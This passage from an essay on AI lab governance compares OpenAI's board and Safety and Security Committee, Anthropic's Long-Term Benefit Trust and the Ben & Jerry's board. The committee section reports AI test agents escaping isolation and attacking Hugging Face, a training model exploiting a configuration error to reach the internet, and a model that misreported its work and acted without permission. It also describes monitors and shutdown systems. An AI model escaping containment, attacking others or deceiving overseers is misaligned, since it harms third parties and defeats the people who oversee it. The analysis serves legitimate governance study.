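Toner testified by video that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media* reports that she gave this as one example of a wider pattern of secrecy, dishonesty and resistance to oversight. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication before the release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her account agrees with Toner's, but she was not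 a neutral witness, because she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

Sutskever testified that he had spent a year gathering evidence of Altman's alleged dishonesty, as The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports. The resulting document was 52 pages long. He told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including creating safe artificial general intelligence, according to 97.9 WEVE. He also disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion. Murati said that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive with her, but that she had still wanted him to remain chief executive.

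Altman denied trying to deceive the board, spoke of "misunderstandings" and criticized how the directors handled his removal. On May 18 the jury rejected Musk's suit. The case concerned OpenAI's turn toward profit, so the verdict does not settle who was right about the dismissal.

The former directors had reason to defend their decision, but their testimony fits the statement they issued in 2023, before they could have known they would have to repeat it in court. The testimony also shows that, despite their legal powers, they depended for information on the executives they were supposed to supervise. Sutskever and Murati knew the most about Altman's conduct and had discussed his removal beforehand, yet both signed the letter against the board.

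### Ben & Jerry's and its owner

Ben & Jerry's was known for supporting progressive causes when the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000. To win the deal, Unilever agreed to give the subsidiary an 11-seat board and fill only two of the seats itself. The other nine belonged to independent directors, who chose their own successors. Only a majority of the independent directors could remove one of them.

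This board had much narrower powers than OpenAI's. It had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and brand integrity, and could block uses of the trademark it reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and through him controlled the money, staff and daily operations.

For two decades the board and Unilever kept their disputes private. The board says that in 2008 it objected to closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever kept the factory open.

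In July 2020 the Ben & Jerry's board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements beyond the country's 1967 borders. Israeli law bars a company from refusing to sell there while it sells in the rest of the country, so Avi Zinger, the local licensee, kept supplying them. On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his license when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive had added to the announcement, over the board's objections, a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board disowned the statement the same day.

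At least half a dozen American states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever's shares. Zinger sued, as did a group of Unilever's investors, and politicians from both parties criticized the decision. The activist investor Nelson Peltz advised Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022, and two months later Jope announced his retirement.

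It is hard to say how much of this damage the ice cream board caused. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value over a short period in 2021. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports a fall of $20–26 billion over the following months. But Unilever also published disappointing results in July 2021, and its shares fell again in January 2022 when investors learned of its failed bid for a large consumer health business. Either event could account for much of the loss and for Jope's departure.

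In June 2022, six months before the license was due to expire, Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the rights to make and sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names in Israel and the settlements for as long as he liked, so the board's decision never took effect. The board had announced it 17 months in advance. Although delay protects Rogoff's central banker, here it gave the owner, Unilever, time to find a way around the decision.

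The board sued Unilever in 2022 and settled that December in return for payments to human rights groups and purchases from Palestinian almond farmers. It sued again in 2024. In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. It then required the rest to sign its code of conduct, and they resigned instead. The former directors are challenging these changes in court. If they lose, Magnum will have cleared the whole board by rewriting its bylaws, even though it had no power to dismiss independent directors.

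### Fried and Reiter's case against mission boards

Fried and Reiter argue that a mission board may do too much as well as too little. Critics usually expect it to do too little, because it needs investors' money and the goodwill of employees who own shares. It may do too much because a company can reward directors for profit, which is easy to measure, but has no comparable way to reward them for benefiting humanity. Directors who choose their own successors also answer to nobody. They may therefore hurt investors and bring about the opposite of what they intended, a danger that Fried and Reiter call "Ben & Jerry's risk".

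Zinger was about to lose a license but instead became the permanent owner of the business. OpenAI's directors removed a chief executive they did not trust, but he returned and most of them left. Sutskever and Murati later left too and founded competing companies. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI may well have become less safe as a result.

Not every company controlled by a foundation or trust runs this risk. Hershey's controlling trust uses its income from the chocolate maker to support a school, and Novo Nordisk's controlling foundation uses its income from the drug maker to pay for medical research. Both want their companies to make money, as other shareholders do. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that combined profit-seeking investors with a board whose mission sharply conflicts with profit. The third is Anthropic, where a large enough majority of shareholders can end the mission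 trustees' power. Fried thinks this safeguard makes the arrangement workable.

They also doubt that a mission board at one or two AI companies would do society much good, since less careful companies would take up whatever projects it stopped. This may be too pessimistic, because in Gan's race model a large enough cut by one developer still lowered the risk.

Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. But most of the facts of both cases are public, so readers can judge his argument for themselves.

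### How much two cases can show

Fried and Reiter acknowledge that they have seen only two boards of this kind that investors could not dismiss. Even if only a quarter of such boards ended in disaster, two chosen at random would both do so about one time in sixteen. The record also overrepresents conflict, because the press reports public battles but not factories that stay open. The Ben & Jerry's board worked tolerably well for about twenty years before it failed.

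The Ben & Jerry's case may be evidence against vague mandates more than against independent boards. Fried and Reiter argue that the Israeli-Palestinian conflict lay outside the company's historical mission, which its charter called nonpartisan and which concerned matters such as sustainable farming and charity. The board disagreed, citing its responsibility for the social mission. The mandate was loose enough to support both readings, and Tucker's requirement of a clear goal would have ruled it out.

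*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) draws nearly the opposite lesson, that Ben & Jerry's mission was exposed to an unchecked parent company and the board needed more protection, because Unilever could give away the Israeli business without the board's consent. The two readings agree on what happened but differ over whether the board should have prevailed, which depends partly on what one thinks of its decision.

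OpenAI's directors may not have been acting on safety concerns when they dismissed the chief executive. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. But the distinction matters less than it seems, because a board charged with keeping AI safe cannot do so if it cannot believe the chief executive.

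A stronger objection to Fried and Reiter is that OpenAI's directors failed because they prepared badly and explained too little. WilmerHale found that they had acted within their powers but too fast, without warning important partners or making a full inquiry. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Murati, whom the directors chose as interim chief executive, wanted Altman to stay. She testified that she pressed them for a fuller justification and feared that the company would collapse. CTech reports that Sutskever deliberately stayed off the internet that weekend and at first knew nothing of the staff revolt or Microsoft's plans.

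The directors could have prepared better by publishing a few documented examples, having a permanent successor ready and speaking to Nadella before he heard the news from others. Some employees would then have hesitated to sign. But the directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to organize resistance as soon as he suspected anything. Even with better preparation, the staff would still have held shares and Microsoft could still have hired them all. Poor preparation probably explains why the board lost so quickly and completely, but the design gave its opponents their strong position. It left the board with little independence, because the board could prevail only by carrying out a surprise perfectly.

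### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended years of talks with the laboratory about giving it more autonomy. DeepMind's founders had proposed an independent legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, arguing that a single company should not control very powerful AI.

DeepMind had little bargaining power because Google already owned it and paid most of its bills. By contrast, Unilever had accepted an independent board because it needed one to complete a purchase, and OpenAI's investors had accepted the nonprofit's control because the nonprofit was there before they invested. An owner that has already secured a laboratory and its staff has much less reason to give up power, so a laboratory that wants an independent authority should ask for one before it takes the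 money.

### Dismissal and the safety share

The power to dismiss a chief executive is too blunt for managing compute. In the earlier illustration, the original plan gives safety 40% of research compute, but management chooses 30% at crunch time. A board that can only hire and fire has to accept the 30% or remove the chief executive. A successor who feels the same temptation and gives safety the same weight will also choose 30%.

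Even with a perfect successor available, the board would often do better to accept a shortfall than to dismiss management. In the illustration, a share d points below the plan adds 2·d² to the loss, so management's ten-point shortfall adds 200. If a dismissal would add 500, through lost staff and months of confusion, the board should tolerate any share above about 24%. Management can then choose its preferred 30% without risking dismissal, and the board's power has no effect on the decision.

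The threat of dismissal can work when failure is easy to see, as it was under New Zealand's inflation target, and when the dismissal won't be reversed. OpenAI's directors had no comparable measure of safety. Their attempt to replace Altman was reversed in less than a week, which gives his successors less reason to fear a board than he had.

An authority that set the safety share directly could order 35% in one quarter and 40% in the next, and reverse the increase if it proved to be a mistake. A move from 30% to 40% would take about a seventh of the capabilities teams' compute. Some researchers might leave over that, especially if a rival offered them more, but it seems very unlikely that 700 of them would sign a letter of protest. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to give such an order. To use that power well, they would have needed reliable figures on how the company used its compute,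 and according to Toner, management had not even told them in advance about the release of ChatGPT.

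## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's directors learned in November 2023 that the power to dismiss a chief executive is hard to use. The next board set up the Safety and Security Committee, which later gained the narrower power to hold back a model it considers unsafe. The committee is OpenAI's closest equivalent to a safety-weighted authority, and in 2026 the company faced several decisions of the kind such an authority is meant to make.

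### From advice to oversight

OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee on May 28, 2024, the same month it disbanded the Superalignment team. Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on the committee were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. Five senior employees also joined, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman would therefore help write the recommendations, consider them as a director and carry them out as chief executive.

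The committee began with a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body. Altman left, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. Management would brief the members on safety tests before each major release. Along with the full board, they could delay a release until the company had dealt with their concerns.

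OpenAI also said that the committee would approve a new framework of criteria for launching models. Later documents give the committee a weaker role. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, defines dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards they require. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, management approves or rejects the recommendations, and the committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union, requires management to present material changes to the committee. The general counsel and several department heads can propose changes, but the committee is not listed among those who can.

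Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, calls the newer framework a watered-down version of the older one. The newer framework lacks the requirement that OpenAI stop developing any model that reaches the highest risk level, and it mostly covers models that OpenAI has released. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach. But OpenAI has designated the newer framework as its official one under California law, and violating it can lead to penalties.

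### The agreements with California and Delaware

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change, on conditions that strengthened the committee's legal basis.

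Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", when they deal with safety and security. In the earlier illustration, this would reduce the temptation b rather than raise the weight on safety. A director who obeyed the rule would ignore the profits from capabilities work when they conflicted with safety. But the rule cannot stop her from wanting the company to win, and it applies only if she and her colleagues regard the decision as a matter of safety or security.

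The committee belongs to the nonprofit rather than the company. It oversees OpenAI's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. The agreement calls for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own standards.

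The California agreement does not cover how OpenAI divides its research compute, and compute is not in Not For Private Gain's list of the commitments in both agreements. The committee could argue that devoting very little compute to alignment is an unsafe practice in model development and therefore needs its approval. Management could reply that almost any research decision affects safety somehow, so this reading would let the committee run the company. Outsiders cannot tell who would be right, because OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as "safety and security".

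Another clause might give the nonprofit some compute of its own. It requires the company to provide, free of charge, the staff, AI models and other resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, and the nonprofit's board decides any disagreement about what is reasonable. The nonprofit could perhaps use this clause to run its own safety tests on OpenAI's models, but that would not change how the company divides the rest of its compute. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" rather than a research organization.

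### Who could overrule the committee

The nonprofit's board gave the committee its powers by written resolution in September 2024 and could presumably revoke them the same way. The nonprofit must notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but it does not need his consent. The agreement also sets no fixed terms for the committee's members. Most of the people who could weaken the committee are also directors of the company. When Not For Private Gain published its assessment in early September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

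The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the company's board. California imposed the same condition, so OpenAI had until late October 2026 to find a second such director besides Kolter. The two directors it added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. Not For Private Gain notes that Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

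On September 9, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. The only board he mentions in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) is the nonprofit's. He appears to be the second director the agreements require, although he does not explicitly say that he will stay off the company's board.

Christiano resembles Rogoff's conservative central banker more closely than a typical company director does. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. Rogoff suggested judging candidates partly by their past statements, and Christiano published these views as he took the job. But he is only one member, and the committee's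 influence also depends on how much it knows about the company.

### What the committee can see

The California agreement lets the committee's chair attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He also receives everything the board receives, including any additional information about safety. These rights help only if management keeps the board informed. Helen Toner has said that management failed to do so before ChatGPT's launch.

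The members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have staff to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit had hired people to make grants but had not appointed a chief executive. Its board has the final word on what support it reasonably needs, so a lack of legal rights does not explain the apparent absence of oversight staff. The board either has not asked for investigators or has not disclosed that it has them. Part-time directors without staff could read a summary of how the company uses its compute, but they could hardly check how managers had classified thousands of research jobs.

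Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee in November 2025, particularly if it could hire staff (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). Ten months later he co-signed Not For Private Gain's assessment. OpenAI had subpoenaed him during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, so he is not a neutral observer. But if he and his colleagues are wrong about the gaps they describe, OpenAI could easily show it, for instance by publishing the contract or stating how many people work for the committee.

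OpenAI could do this in its public mission report, which the California agreement requires at least once a year. The first was due around late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, and OpenAI had not published one by early September. Not For Private Gain wants the report to describe what the committee knew about each safety incident, when the committee used its powers and what resources it has. The agreement only requires the report to show progress toward the mission, so OpenAI could comply without disclosing any of this.

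### Two requests for delay

When O'Brien asked in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. He had to say more in May 2026, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that many other times it had asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. He also said that management had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain quotes this testimony from the transcript.

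The committee used its authority more than once, management complied, and nobody threatened to resign. This record is better evidence than a written power alone. Delaying a release disrupts the company much less than the attempt to dismiss Altman did, and the committee can lift the delay when the company fixes the problem.

It is harder to tell how much the committee achieved. Kolter did not say in his testimony which models it delayed, for how long or over what concerns. The lack of resistance could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee, like Lohmann's central banker, asks only for what management will accept. Even in that case the committee might make a difference, but judging how much would require knowing what management planned before hearing from it.

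### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

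Not For Private Gain argues from OpenAI's published account that the company could have prevented the attack. On June 27, employees linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. OpenAI's employees and managers made these decisions about whether dangerous research should continue. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew of the warning signs. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but this does not show whether it had a role before the attack.

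The incident exposed a limit of the committee's power, which is aimed mainly at releases. OpenAI had not yet released all the models involved, and the harm came from testing them inside the company. The committee's mandate covers development as well as deployment, so it could have asked questions about the tests. But a months-long internal test, unlike a release, has no obvious point at which the committee would review it.

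### Pausing and restarting training

OpenAI first responded by stopping its models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems until it had secured each type of work. It then spent two weeks without running reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the new security standards caused significant costs and delays to research.

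OpenAI had another reason for caution after determining on August 7 that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level of cyber capability, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. At that level the framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model, but it did not specify them. OpenAI had intended to update the framework before any model became that dangerous but had not done so. On August 18 it announced that it would adopt new safeguards and revise the framework.

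Help Net Security attributes the August decisions to the company and does not mention the committee. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28 and had not updated the framework by early September. Management was therefore deciding whether its precautions were good enough before it had finished writing the standard for them. Not For Private Gain describes the safeguards for Astra as "improvised at the moment of need". An outside body with authority over training could have required OpenAI to finish the standard before the restart, although writing it might have taken longer than securing the systems.

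On September 20, about three weeks after the restart, a model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. A second AI model that monitors training detected the problem, an improvement on July, when OpenAI learned of the attack from its victim. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that training resumed on October 1, after OpenAI disconnected the models from the internet.

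On September 28, OpenAI announced that it had also dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). According to her interview with the Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

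Jain's explanation and Altman's later comments present this as management's decision. Altman told CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. The committee may have privately discussed the model or either pause, but the public accounts attribute none of these decisions to it, even though halting a release is its clearest power.

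### Safety cases for training

On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed a more formal way to decide whether training should continue. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI, because each new level of capability can bring behavior that nobody predicted.

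Under the proposal, several senior managers review the safety case, and each can veto the run. They include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). The managers in charge of the run are accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. A run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time.

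Giving every reviewer a veto lets the most cautious one decide, which is a simple way to put extra weight on safety. The performance reviews work a little like Walsh's contract, because they penalize managers whose projects go wrong. But every reviewer works for OpenAI, and a head of safety who often stops profitable runs may worry about her job.

By November, OpenAI had built the requirement into its research systems. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. A central system called Control Room checks whether each job still has permission to run and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Control Room fails, the jobs that depend on it also lose permission to run.

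According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, the committee oversees management's determinations about risk, and the Safety Advisory Group may also review them. The table shows who makes each decision.

| Decision | Who makes it | The committee's role |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Management, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Can require safeguards or halt the release |
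| Continuing a frontier training run | Senior managers, each with a veto | Oversight, and a right of approval whose scope OpenAI has not published |
| Stopping a research job | Employees and automated monitors | None stated |
| Changing the Frontier Governance Framework | Management, through its legal department | Receives material changes |
| Dividing research compute | Management | None stated |

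The committee could still influence compute through its power over releases, for example by refusing to approve a model until the company had done more alignment research on it. In the earlier illustration, moving the safety share from management's preferred 30% to the planned 40% adds 200 to management's loss. If a blocked release would add more than that, management would rather provide the compute.

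This threat may weaken during crunch time, when the stakes are highest, because a company's best model may be worth more as an internal researcher than as a product. Management could then leave the model unreleased and use it to build the next one. Halting a release need not interfere much with research. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra's release was halted, but OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base model. To control the share of research compute that goes to safety, a body would need authority over what models do inside the company.

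### Safety work went first

The August pause also included something close to the reallocation that Ajeya Cotra recommends. Many of Astra's training and evaluation jobs had to wait until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems, and Help Net Security reports that the company prioritized moving safety and alignment work. OpenAI therefore chose, at a dangerous moment and within weeks of the incident, to let safety research resume ahead of other work.

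OpenAI published no figures, so the effect on the safety share is unknown. The share can rise without safety researchers getting more compute. Suppose safety work normally uses 10 of 100 units of research compute, and the secure systems can hold only 40 units at first. If all the safety work moves first, its share of the running work rises to 25%, but it still uses 10 units. When the other jobs return, the share falls back to 10%.

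Management also had a practical reason to put safety first. It wanted more evidence that its models were aligned before it started its largest training run, so capabilities work could not fully resume until safety researchers supplied that evidence. In the illustration, this counts as a positive surprise e. The episode shows that a developer can change its priorities quickly, but it is weaker evidence that management would do so if safety work did not help capabilities research resume.

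The new monitoring also complicates the accounts. OpenAI estimates that it adds 20% to the compute used to run the models it monitors. If the company counted all of this as safety work, monitoring would make up one sixth of the total for those jobs, even if no one ran any new alignment experiments. Monitoring does make the systems safer, but an authority that ordered a higher safety share would have to decide whether to count it.

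### Restraint before and after an incident

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 can support the view that it needs no outside authority. Management interrupted valuable training twice, delayed its largest run and gave up a new model, apparently without an order from anyone. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), published by the Greek technology site InfoCom, reports that OpenAI later cited the suspension of its training and evaluation as a choice it had made for safety despite the competitive disadvantage. A management that cared only about speed would not have done this. Managers also knew the systems well enough to act within days, which a part-time committee might find difficult.

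The timing supports a less favorable view, because both training pauses came only after models had escaped their limits. OpenAI let the July evaluations continue despite warnings, and it did not work out safeguards for the Critical level until a model might already have reached it. David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI before he resigned, argues that the company fixes problems only when they emerge. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he blames a habit of trial and error. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, makes a broader accusation in a lawsuit against OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes him as citing 80 incidents and a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". He has yet to prove this in court, but the suit shows that an official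 with the power to sue OpenAI is watching it.

A pause after an incident cannot show which of these views is right. In the illustration, a bad surprise of 20 points leads management to raise the safety share from 30% to 40%. Outsiders would see a large and costly increase, but the plan would now call for 50%, so management would still be 10 points below it, as before.

Restraint when nothing has gone wrong would be stronger evidence, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest. OpenAI found the problems in its own tests before the public could use the model. However, the decision came only eight days after the September incident and one day before AI executives met President Trump in Washington. OpenAI may also have given up little, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and customers would not have wanted a successor that deceived them and exceeded its instructions. The harder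 test would be a model that customers want and that speeds up OpenAI's research, but whose risks only the safety staff can see.

OpenAI's proposals suggest that it finds such restraint hard to sustain alone. InfoCom reports that Altman and Greg Brockman want common safety standards, so that companies that take more precautions do not fall behind. They also want companies to prove they have adequate safeguards before their models pass set capability levels. Their text does not explain how anyone would enforce these limits.

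The less favorable view fits the record better, but this does not mean the committee would have done better than management. The committee already had a mandate to oversee safety in model development, and there is no public sign that it intervened before the attack in July. If nobody told it about the June 27 warning, a stronger right to stop training would not have helped. If it did know, its members either agreed that the tests could continue or did not use their authority.

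## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. It has no stated power to hold back a model. OpenAI's committee has that power but does not choose who runs the company.

### A trust that elects directors

An ordinary trust holds property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees mismanage it. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which instead serves a goal, in this case the company's own goal of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Because the trust has no individual beneficiaries who could sue, the trust agreement lets the company enforce its terms, along with groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Both could lose money if the trustees were very cautious, so they have more reason to challenge the trustees for too much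 caution than for too little.

The trust has five seats, and trustees serve one-year terms. They own no shares in Anthropic, get none of its profits and are paid only for their time. Anthropic's board chose the first five in 2023 after a year-long search. Trustees now choose their successors "in consultation with the company", as Anthropic put it in 2026.

The trustees' power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which pays nothing and gives them the right to elect and remove certain directors. Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021, then had lawyers and legal scholars look for weaknesses before it created the Class T stock in 2023. The number of directors the trust could elect was to grow with time and with the money Anthropic raised, reaching a majority within four years. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted to be able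 to correct it early on. It also thought a young company often works best when it has few people to consult.

Trust appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board in April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. They lost that majority about five weeks later, on May 22, when Jay Kreps, a software executive whom the trust had put on the board in 2024, stepped down. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) listed one of the trust's four seats as still vacant on October 7.

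The vacancy left six directors, three of whom the trust had chosen. The others were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei's side would have won if the board had split along these lines. The trust could have regained its majority by filling the seat, but it left the seat empty for at least four and a half months.

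### From the trustees to the safety share

The trustees have only indirect influence over how compute is divided. They pick directors, the directors oversee the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and he and his managers allocate the compute. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that Anthropic's prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. The prospectus also doesn't give them the power to dismiss Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out.

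A majority of the directors could nevertheless order management to devote a set share of research compute to safety. Delaware law puts the board in charge of a company's business, and the trust could look for candidates who favor such an order. There is no public sign that it has. In 2023 Anthropic said it did not expect the trustees to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It wanted them to deal with extreme, long-range matters, such as ensuring that executives have an incentive to test models for catastrophic risks rather than to reach the market first. The safety share fits neither category well, because management can change it within a week but the effects at crunch time could be permanent.

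Unlike the trustees, the directors have a financial stake in capabilities work. Reed Hastings, the Netflix cofounder and Anthropic's lead independent director, holds 9,410 shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They were worth about $780,000 at the IPO price. A charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more. Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official whom the trust also elected, had a proposed purchase of $3 million.

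These sums are modest for such wealthy men, and Hastings cannot spend the charitable fund's money on himself. But Anthropic said in 2023 that directors usually put stockholders first partly because companies often pay directors in shares. The trust could weaken that incentive by choosing directors who agree to hold no shares in Anthropic.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance investors' interests against its public purpose, even on matters of safety. OpenAI's agreement with California rules out such balancing on safety matters. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in a listed company a holding worth $2 million is enough to do so.

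### What the trustees learn and approve

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and a designated officer decided whether safeguards were good enough to continue training or release a model. They had to share their decision and the evidence for it with the board and the trust before going ahead. The board approved changes to the policy in consultation with the trustees but did not need their consent.

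Under these rules the trustees would know about a dangerous model but could only advise. The Class T stock also entitles the trust to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. That presumably includes a sale of the company, but probably not a cut in safety's share of research compute from 10% to 5%.

A right to bring in outside experts would help more. The blogger thesythesis.ai writes in *The Filing* that the trust can request external review of the company's risk reports. If so, the trustees could have experts check the labels behind Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research compute that goes to safety, which they could hardly do themselves.

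The board's safety and risk committee would be a natural place to review the safety share. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists Narasimhan and Liddell as the committee's members. The trust elected both, but neither comes from AI research, so they too would depend on what managers and outside experts told them.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for this job but exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder elects most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over its board, so Amodei can serve on the committee.

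### Trustees chosen for judgment

In October 2026 the trust had four members and an empty seat. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the members. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in mid-2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October, as CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a trustee when Bernanke was appointed, was no longer a member.

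Bernanke's appointment can be compared with that of Rogoff's central banker. Bernanke led the Fed through the 2008 financial crisis and later won a Nobel Prize for his research on banks and financial crises. In Anthropic's announcement, he said that AI's potential is enormous, "and so is the range of outcomes", and that the results will depend partly on the institutions people build around it. Daniela Amodei said his judgment would help the company anticipate how AI affects workers and economies. Shah praised his "expertise, independence, and sound judgment" and called this the standard the trust looks for.

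Rogoff's standard for an appointee was extra concern for the long-run goal, but Anthropic's announcement does not indicate how Bernanke would weigh safety against faster progress. He will advise on the company's economic research, among other things, which suggests the trust wanted him for his knowledge of economics and his experience in a crisis.

The first group of trustees came closer to Rogoff's idea because it included Paul Christiano, a specialist in AI risk who has since joined OpenAI's committee. Only Shah remains of the original five. The trustees choose their own successors, and they have replaced Christiano with people known for other work, though the new trustees may care a great deal about safety in private. Walsh's point that a conservative banker would prefer a still more conservative one would predict the opposite trend.

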